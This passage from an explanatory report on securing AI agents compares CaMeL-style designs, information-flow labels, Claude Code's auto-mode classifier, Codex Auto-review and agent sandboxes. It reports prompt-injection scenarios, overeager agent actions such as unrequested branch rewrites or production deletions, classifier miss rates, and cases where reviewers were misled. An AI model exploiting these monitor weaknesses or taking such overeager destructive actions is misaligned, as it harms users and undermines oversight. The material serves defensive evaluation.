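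The notes can still contain false information. If they name last year's budget instead of this year's, the assistant sends last year's, and no policy blocks it as long as Bob is allowed to read both files. A summary or reply that the reading model drafts from a stranger's text can contain false information in the same way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed program does not stop injected text from changing the body of an email that the program was going to send anyway.

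Somebody has to write the policies that limit this kind of harm. A policy that lets any colleague receive any file would keep Bob's document from outsiders, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending Bob the payroll. A very strict policy requires approval so often that it wears users out. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged the burdens of writing policies and approving actions. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can think through such rules because he finds it hard himself.

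Some requests also cannot be planned in advance. If the user had said "do whatever I agreed to do at the meeting", the planning model could not have written the program without knowing what was in the notes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of calls, ending in the same answer, solves it whatever the tools return, and data-dependent otherwise. Its example of a data-dependent task is a request to complete everything due today on a to-do list. In such tasks, the agent's actions legitimately depend in part on a stranger's text, so no design can block that text's influence and still complete the task.

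Finally, the guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified two ways secret information could pass through CaMeL without the right label. Debenedetti and colleagues had not proved the tracking correct, and called such a proof an important next step.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Designers of competing systems have since rerun CaMeL and found larger losses. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Many ordinary tasks take a recipient or an amount from a message, and a strict policy probably blocks some of these along with the attacks.

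*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results on the whole suite for CaMeL, Progent (the permission system from the previous section) and a new system called SecureClaw.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Successful attacks (of 629) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 | 195 | 0 |
| Progent | 59 | 337 | At least 20 |
| SecureClaw | 59 | 356 | 20 fewer than Progent |

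CaMeL completed about 30% of the tasks with or without an attack, as expected if injected text cannot alter the plan. Progent and SecureClaw completed twice as many ordinary tasks. The comparison used adapted copies of the released code for CaMeL and Progent, which may understate their performance, and SecureClaw's designers had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a company choosing an assistant would have to decide whether CaMeL's record of no successful attacks in 629 justifies completing half as many tasks.

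### Simpler designs

An assistant with a narrow job may not need an interpreter that tracks every value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. In the most elaborate design, the agent writes a program, and they give CaMeL as an example. Another of the six is the two-model arrangement that CaMeL builds on.

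In the most restrictive design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Such an assistant could open the meeting notes for the user, but it could not read the document's title in them, so the user would have to pick the document. Injected text has no effect because the model never reads it.

The assistant could instead commit to a list of steps before it reads anything: open the notes, find the document, email Bob. The notes could then change which document it attaches and what the message says, but not the recipient or the number of emails. This gives much of CaMeL's protection with far less engineering, but it lacks the labels CaMeL would use to catch a document Bob should not have.

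Another design suits searches through many files. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file can get itself sent to accounts, which its author could also have achieved by writing a real invoice. The last of the six designs deals with injection in the user's own prompt by removing that prompt before the model writes its answer, so it would not help with the notes.

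Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider asking the user to approve every email. They judge this a light burden at a desktop computer but a much heavier one on a voice assistant, where the user cannot easily inspect an attachment. Even an attentive user can miss a subtle change to a long message. The researchers expect fixed plans to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The re-tests of CaMeL suggest this is too optimistic, at least for a general assistant with strict policies.

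### Labels without a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but restricts what it may do based on what it has read. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If Bob and Carol may both read the notes but only Bob may read the document, a message that draws on both may go to Bob but not to Carol.

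The model's whole conversation has a label too. If the assistant reads the notes directly, the conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy can forbid the assistant to send email from then on. FIDES avoids this by putting the notes in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Unlike a system that hides all tool results, FIDES hides only those that would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read trusted data and adjust its plan.

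When the model needs information from a hidden text, a second model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for an instruction, so a policy may treat it as trusted. This is riskier than it may appear if the answer decides something important, such as whether to pay a bill. Garby and colleagues also warn that a reviewer cannot easily tell an intended exception from a leak. Costa and colleagues did not enable this option in their own evaluation.

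FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Without policies, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough by itself. With policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

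### Recovering the lost usefulness

Several systems from 2026 try to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. SecureClaw, like FIDES, lets the agent see the result of each call before choosing the next. This helps explain why SecureClaw completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL in the comparison above.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which an agent's designer decides when to isolate a conversation and when to let information through. Every value carries a label, and a program can treat untrusted data as trusted only in an explicit step that a reviewer can find. They proved in Lean, which LeanGuard also uses, that information cannot otherwise pass between labels in ways the rules forbid, even when the agent writes and runs new code. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. With enforcement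 on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The attacker still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Plans are harder to write for an assistant that works through a screen, because they must be written before it is clear whether the mail program will be open or a pop-up will cover the button. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for all the situations it could predict. A separate model looks at the screen during the run, and its answers determine which branch the interpreter follows. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of its parts were fallbacks that a given run would not use. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models and improved that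 of some smaller ones by up to 19%.

Policies are also less useful when an agent operates a screen. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a given position might open a message or delete it. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their system without policies, and found that deceptive screen content could still make the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Checking the screen a second way, or with a second model, reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

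Another remedy is to allow repairs to the plan. If Bob's document has moved, a CaMeL program that does not handle this case fails. In *Kaer* (2026), an agent that runs into trouble can report the cause only in a narrow form, and the planner revises the plan from that report without reading the untrusted text behind it. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if it satisfies every policy, unless the user explicitly authorises an exception. CaMeLoT adds verification before the program runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies only just before a tool call.

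The guarantee also has to hold when one agent gives work to another. Suppose an orchestrator reads the notes and asks a mail agent to write to Bob. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a team can fail even if each agent runs CaMeL, because data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as part of its instructions. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the labels along. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra restrictions reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five they tested.

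## Claude Code: from human approval to an automated check

An assistant built on CaMeL asks its user when a policy cannot clear an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before every shell command and file change. Anthropic came to doubt that people were reading these requests, so in 2026 it gave most of the approval work to a classifier, a language model that decides whether a proposed action may run.

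### Approval as a habit

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude Code laid out a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

These figures alone don't prove that anyone was careless. Most requests are for routine commands such as running a test, and if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting the program built differently.

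Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits in OpenAI's internal traffic, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Requiring approval too often may therefore protect less than requiring it rarely, because people loosen the checks or switch them off.

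Experienced users also supervise differently. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined millions of interactions. Blockchain News reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking each step beforehand and started watching for trouble. That works for mistakes a person can reverse, but a deletion that takes half a second is finished before anyone can interrupt it.

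Part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves, since the product required manual approval by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints this caveat from Anthropic. People who found the agent untrustworthy may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

### The path of a proposed action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check on 24 March as a research preview, and all users could choose it from 10 July. In auto mode, a tool call goes through these steps:

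1. Claude Code applies the fixed permission rules that the user or the organisation has written. A deny rule blocks the call, and an ask rule brings up a request to the user. Narrow allow rules, such as one for a particular test command, let the call run. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any code at all, since they would keep the most damaging commands away from the classifier.
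2. A built-in list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can review such edits through version control, and that a check on each one would slow down ordinary coding.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations elsewhere on the machine and the starting of subagents. The first stage of the classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
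5. If the first stage objects, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer decides. Because only the final instruction has changed, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.
6. An approved call runs. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get round the block.

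After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

In the branch example, Anthropic intends the classifier to block the delete command, and the agent could then ask the programmer which branches she meant. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code denies the call, as LeanGuard does when records are missing.

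### What the classifier reads

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but leaves out the agent's own prose and the results of its tools.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that the agent cannot influence the decision with its own arguments. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that received this claim might allow the deletion. Withholding tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection. The agent still reads those results, so a separate probe scans them first and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attacker then has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and have it propose an action that the classifier will approve without receiving the planted text.

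Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often lacks the facts it needs to decide a case. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few selected facts. It now receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public or private before the agent sends code elsewhere.

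### Block rules and consent

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 block rules in four groups. The groups cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. A short list of exceptions allows harmless actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the servers that host its repository, and a company can add its own.

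A user's explicit consent usually overrides a block rule, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the user's message must describe the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a branch's history; the user must ask it to overwrite that branch. A few rules, including the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user asks for.

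Unlike the coded refund rule in the airline and retail tests, these rules are English sentences that a model has to interpret. They can cover situations that no programmer listed, but their limits are less firm. One developer's personal exception can override the organisation's ordinary block rule. To rule out an action completely, an administrator has to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier.

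The rules also change between versions. In March, the defaults blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch. By October, they allowed this for the repository in use but still blocked overwriting the branch's history. A team that relied on the earlier default would now need an ask rule to have a person approve these changes.

### Checks on handing work to subagents

An orchestrator's instruction looks like a user's request once it reaches a subagent, so Claude Code runs the classifier when the orchestrator assigns the work, while the user's own messages are still available for comparison. If the orchestrator has turned "find out why the tests fail" into "delete the test database", the classifier can block the assignment.

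Claude Code runs a second check when the subagent returns its results, because something the subagent read may have redirected it. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the results, with a warning attached. The warning can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, but each of the subagent's tool calls has already gone through the same checks as the orchestrator's.

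### Error rates in March 2026

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked (false positives) | Overeager actions missed (false negatives) | Artificial data leaks missed (false negatives) |
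|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, a share invented for the example. With both stages, the classifier stops about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so five out of six blocks are false alarms. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of the dangerous actions but block nearly 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore lets through about one more dangerous action but blocks about 800 fewer harmless ones. The remaining false alarms are tolerable mainly because the agent can usually continue another way after a block.

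The 17% is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission to rewrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm. It considers auto mode clearly better for people who had switched permission checks off, and arguably worse for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

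### Do people do better?

Anthropic later tried to measure how many people review permission requests carefully. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

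The classifier stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Both allowed about 110. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is the most direct evidence that repeated requests wear people out, since testers should have refused every planted command.

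The study can't show how programmers behave when their own systems are at risk, because the testers worked on somebody else's code in a test environment, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about ambiguous ones. The study counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often each kind of reviewer would have refused harmless ones.

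Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to analysis of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

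This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when changing important production systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake would be serious, and manual approval will look worse than it is. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use.

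### Tests with outside attackers

Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks with Anthropic inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

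The results on the unseen attacks matter most, because they suggest that Anthropic had done more than patch the examples it was shown. The combined 7% may make the classifier look better than it is, because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had worked on. It also doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer on and 19.03% succeeded with no restrictions.

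Auto mode contributed little to the Claude result. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The reviewer in Codex made a much larger difference, cutting successful attacks by more than two thirds. Zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of a few in a thousand, and the attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model without adapting them to the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser tools, which lacked the protections in each company's browser product, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

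### A test built from ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named a target, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held jobs with similar names, some of which the user had no right to cancel. Fixed rules determined in advance which targets each request authorised.

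Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent in the test, attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were of kinds that auto mode lets through without running the classifier, so it could not have stopped any unauthorised action among them. The classifier also missed most of the unauthorised actions that it did review. In the branch task, which closely resembles the incident in Anthropic's log, auto mode let through 17 of 22. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off. Nearly all of that gain came from restarting services, where the classifier stopped some restarts of systems in live use.

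Ji and colleagues consider their false-negative rate of 81% compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two figures describe different workloads. A false-negative rate is an average over the dangerous actions tested, so it depends on which actions are included. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent had overstepped by accident and somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues' 128 requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the agent to work out the boundary. If a tenth of a company's dangerous actions resembled those in the ambiguous test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 23% of them. If half did, it would miss 49%.

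The classifier's design explains part of the result. To determine whether a job belongs to the user, a check has to look at the system's records, as the refund check in the retail tests looked up the owner of an order. Auto mode keeps most such information from the classifier to protect it from planted text. The classifier seemed to react instead to the apparent scale of an action, flagging deletions of many items more readily than the deletion of one wrong item. It also became stricter when more was at stake, even for authorised actions, blocking 9.2% of them in low-stakes settings and 34.8% in high-stakes settings. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such actions instead of refusing them.

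The test used simulated systems, one model and one run per request. A Claude model judged each action, and a person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so the exact figures may be out of date.

### Judging effects instead of commands

A classifier that reads only a shell command has another limit. The command's effects depend on the files it uses, so the same command can do different things in two projects, and the classifier cannot tell the difference. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before it is reviewed. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network disconnected and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot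 and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared auto mode and Caper on 682 programming tasks from a test suite named SABER, each with an opportunity to do some specific harm. With auto mode handling approvals inside Claude Code, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place and the same models, the rate was 10.0%. The same agent with no approvals had a rate of 19.7%, but it ran in different surrounding software, so the comparison with auto mode is less direct. On a second set of tasks, designed so that the harm was not apparent from the command, the rate was 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

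The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so their figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. They were also testing their own system, Caper, which can only reverse what happens inside its sandbox. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper worked.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex relies first on a sandbox, in which the agent can work freely on the project's files. The agent needs approval only to do something outside the sandbox's limits, such as connecting to the network. When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent decides instead of the user whether to approve the request, and its approval does not change the sandbox itself.

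Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Without Auto-review, Codex would have stopped at each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

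The reviewer in Codex gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's tools, and it can occasionally look things up. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information should help it with questions of ownership like those in the test by Ji and colleagues, but it also exposes the reviewer to the planted text and persuasive explanations that Anthropic chose to keep out. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

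After a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve the exact action that was denied for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that involved running hostile code or leaking data. When injections involving destructive deletions and data tampering were included, it missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those cases too minor to block. Because OpenAI generated these actions, the figures aren't directly comparable with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real ones.

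To assess usability, OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with users' own approvals, and reports that it approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal sessions from March. Users' approvals are a weak standard of correctness, since OpenAI's case for the feature is partly that tired users approve things they don't understand. People who tried to break Auto-review also misled it into approving commands. OpenAI therefore says that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that conceals its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

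### The defaults now

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Some organisations' sessions still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, but users there can switch to auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

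Codex still leaves approvals to the user unless someone turns on Auto-review. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) lists the user as the default reviewer as of May, and OpenAI's 7 August release added a simpler option for handing approvals to Auto-review at launch. A new Codex user therefore starts with a sandbox, no network access and requests to approve, while most new Claude Code users start with a classifier that handles approvals for them.

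Some users limit auto mode or turn it off for certain tasks. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that Anthropic presents as satisfied customers. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the engineering platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks each tool call himself.

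## Three products, three ways to isolate an agent

Human reviewers and classifiers approve some dangerous actions by mistake. Isolation limits what those actions can do. In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates agents in three products for different kinds of users. On claude.ai, its chat service, the agent's code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, used a virtual machine on the user's computer, but new sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default.

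### What enforces the boundary

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox limits which of these requests succeed. The limits apply to the program and any others it starts, so they hold however the original command was worded.

The three products use the following mechanisms:

- Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls, so a program can make only the kinds of request that its filter permits.
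- Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, checks a program's file and network access against a set of rules.
- A container gives a group of programs their own files and network settings but normally shares the host computer's kernel. gVisor, which Google developed, adds a second kernel that handles the container's system calls, so the programs inside have less direct contact with the real one.
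- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtual machines where possible. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers leave the host's kernel exposed to whatever code the agent runs, and a flaw in that kernel could give the code control of the whole computer. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its protection may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

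### A temporary container on claude.ai

When a claude.ai user asks for a spreadsheet, Claude writes a program to build it, and the program runs in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The container has no access to the user's disk, so the agent cannot damage files or read passwords stored there. The user doesn't need to understand any commands. The main risk is to Anthropic's own servers and to other customers, so most of the work before launch was ordinary server security. The design also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and cannot edit the user's files in place.

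Data in the conversation still needs protection. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, agents on individual accounts can download software packages from approved sources, while new Enterprise organisations start with no network access. An organisation's owner can add particular sites or open almost the whole internet. Anthropic warns that planted instructions could then lead Claude to send private data out. Switching off network access stops data from leaving this way but doesn't affect connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a document store.

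### An operating-system sandbox in Claude Code

A coding agent needs the programmer's files and tools, so it can't work in an empty container. After Claude Code's users tired of permission requests, Anthropic added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. By default, a command in the sandbox can read most files on the computer but write only to the project folder and a temporary folder.

The command has no direct network connection. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains before passing traffic on. The list starts empty. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any private key it can read, and without the file limit, it could alter system files to give itself network access.

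In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run without approval as long as they stayed inside the boundary. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show how much damage the sandbox prevented. A sandboxed command can still delete everything in the project folder. However, the remaining prompts are more likely to concern something unusual, so the user may have more reason to read them.

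Anthropic's documentation warns that commands in the sandbox can read credential files unless the user lists them. The user can block a listed credential or, on some systems, mask it. Masking lets a command log in to a service without holding the real credential. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved destinations.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, while local tool servers run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and the user may have to judge whether that is safe. An administrator can disable these retries. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic says the sandbox is not enough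 and recommends isolating the whole Claude Code process.

### A virtual machine for office workers

Most Cowork users can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not rely on their approval. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine. The agent could reach only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user had selected and a configuration folder. The user's passwords stayed in the computer's own password store. For each session, the virtual machine received a token with limited rights that Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's login.

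No program outside this virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. Two of the virtual machine's six isolation mechanisms were outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control inside. The user still had to choose which folders to share and whether the agent could only read them, read and write, or read and write but not delete.

Running everything in the virtual machine made the product fragile, because if the machine failed to start, the agent could not even explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limited the code that the agent ran. But the agent's file and web tools then ran outside the virtual machine, under permission rules enforced by the application, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork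 desktop architecture overview*. A flaw in the application could let those tools exceed their permissions even if the hypervisor worked correctly.

Cowork has since moved most of the way towards the claude.ai design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and local execution remains only for existing desktop installations. The cloud sandbox holds tokens that expire within hours, and the credentials for connectors never enter it. The agent has to go through the desktop app to reach files on the user's computer, and the app gives access only to folders the user has connected. Files opened this way are processed on Anthropic's servers, which some organisations may not accept.

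### Where an upload would stop

Suppose a user types "upload this report", and the agent writes a shell command to send it to an unapproved file-sharing site.

| Design | Reports the command can reach | Where the upload stops |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | Those available in the conversation | The container's network limit |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Almost any on the computer, unless the user has blocked access | The proxy, until the user or classifier decides |
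| Cowork, local virtual machine | Those in connected folders | The virtual machine's network filter |
| Cowork in the cloud | Those in the session or in connected folders | A proxy outside the sandbox |

By default, Claude Code allows the site to be approved during the task. With manual approval, the user decides. In auto mode, the agent has to list the destinations the command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. Approval opens those destinations for that command only. An administrator can instead make the proxy refuse every site outside a fixed list, without asking anyone.

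None of these network limits would stop the upload if the site were already on the list, even if the agent took "this report" to mean a confidential draft rather than the finished version beside it. Cowork would at least keep the agent away from drafts in folders the user had not connected. An upload through a connector would bypass the command's network limits, so the connector needs its own limits, such as permission to read files but not add them.

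### Sandboxes inside individual tools

A fixed boundary applies the same limits whatever a file contains. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose limits that change with each tool call. Their design, developed at Brown University, works as follows:

1. The developer of a tool puts a small sandbox around each operation that uses files or the network.
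2. An analysis program examines the tool's code without running it. It lists what the tool might do and checks that every such operation has a sandbox whose settings the tool cannot change.
3. When the agent calls the tool, software on the user's side compares this list with a policy for the current request. If the call is acceptable, the software sends the tool exact limits, such as the one folder where it may write.

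In one of the tests, an agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project. The file was harmless in one version of the test but contained a secret key in the other. Anthropic's open-source sandbox allowed both uploads because its policy was fixed. Blocking all network access would have protected the key but also prevented the harmless upload. The Brown prototype allowed the harmless upload and protected the key in the other version, which it could do by hiding the settings file while publishing the rest of the project.

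The prototype made the right decision in all six test cases (three scenarios with two versions each), while the fixed sandbox did so in three. These cases illustrate the idea but are too few to establish an error rate. Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. In practice, a person or a model would have to notice the secret key and write a suitable policy. Tool developers would also have to change their code, and the analysis is harder for Python and JavaScript than for Rust, the language used in the prototype.

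### Codex and the missing Windows sandbox

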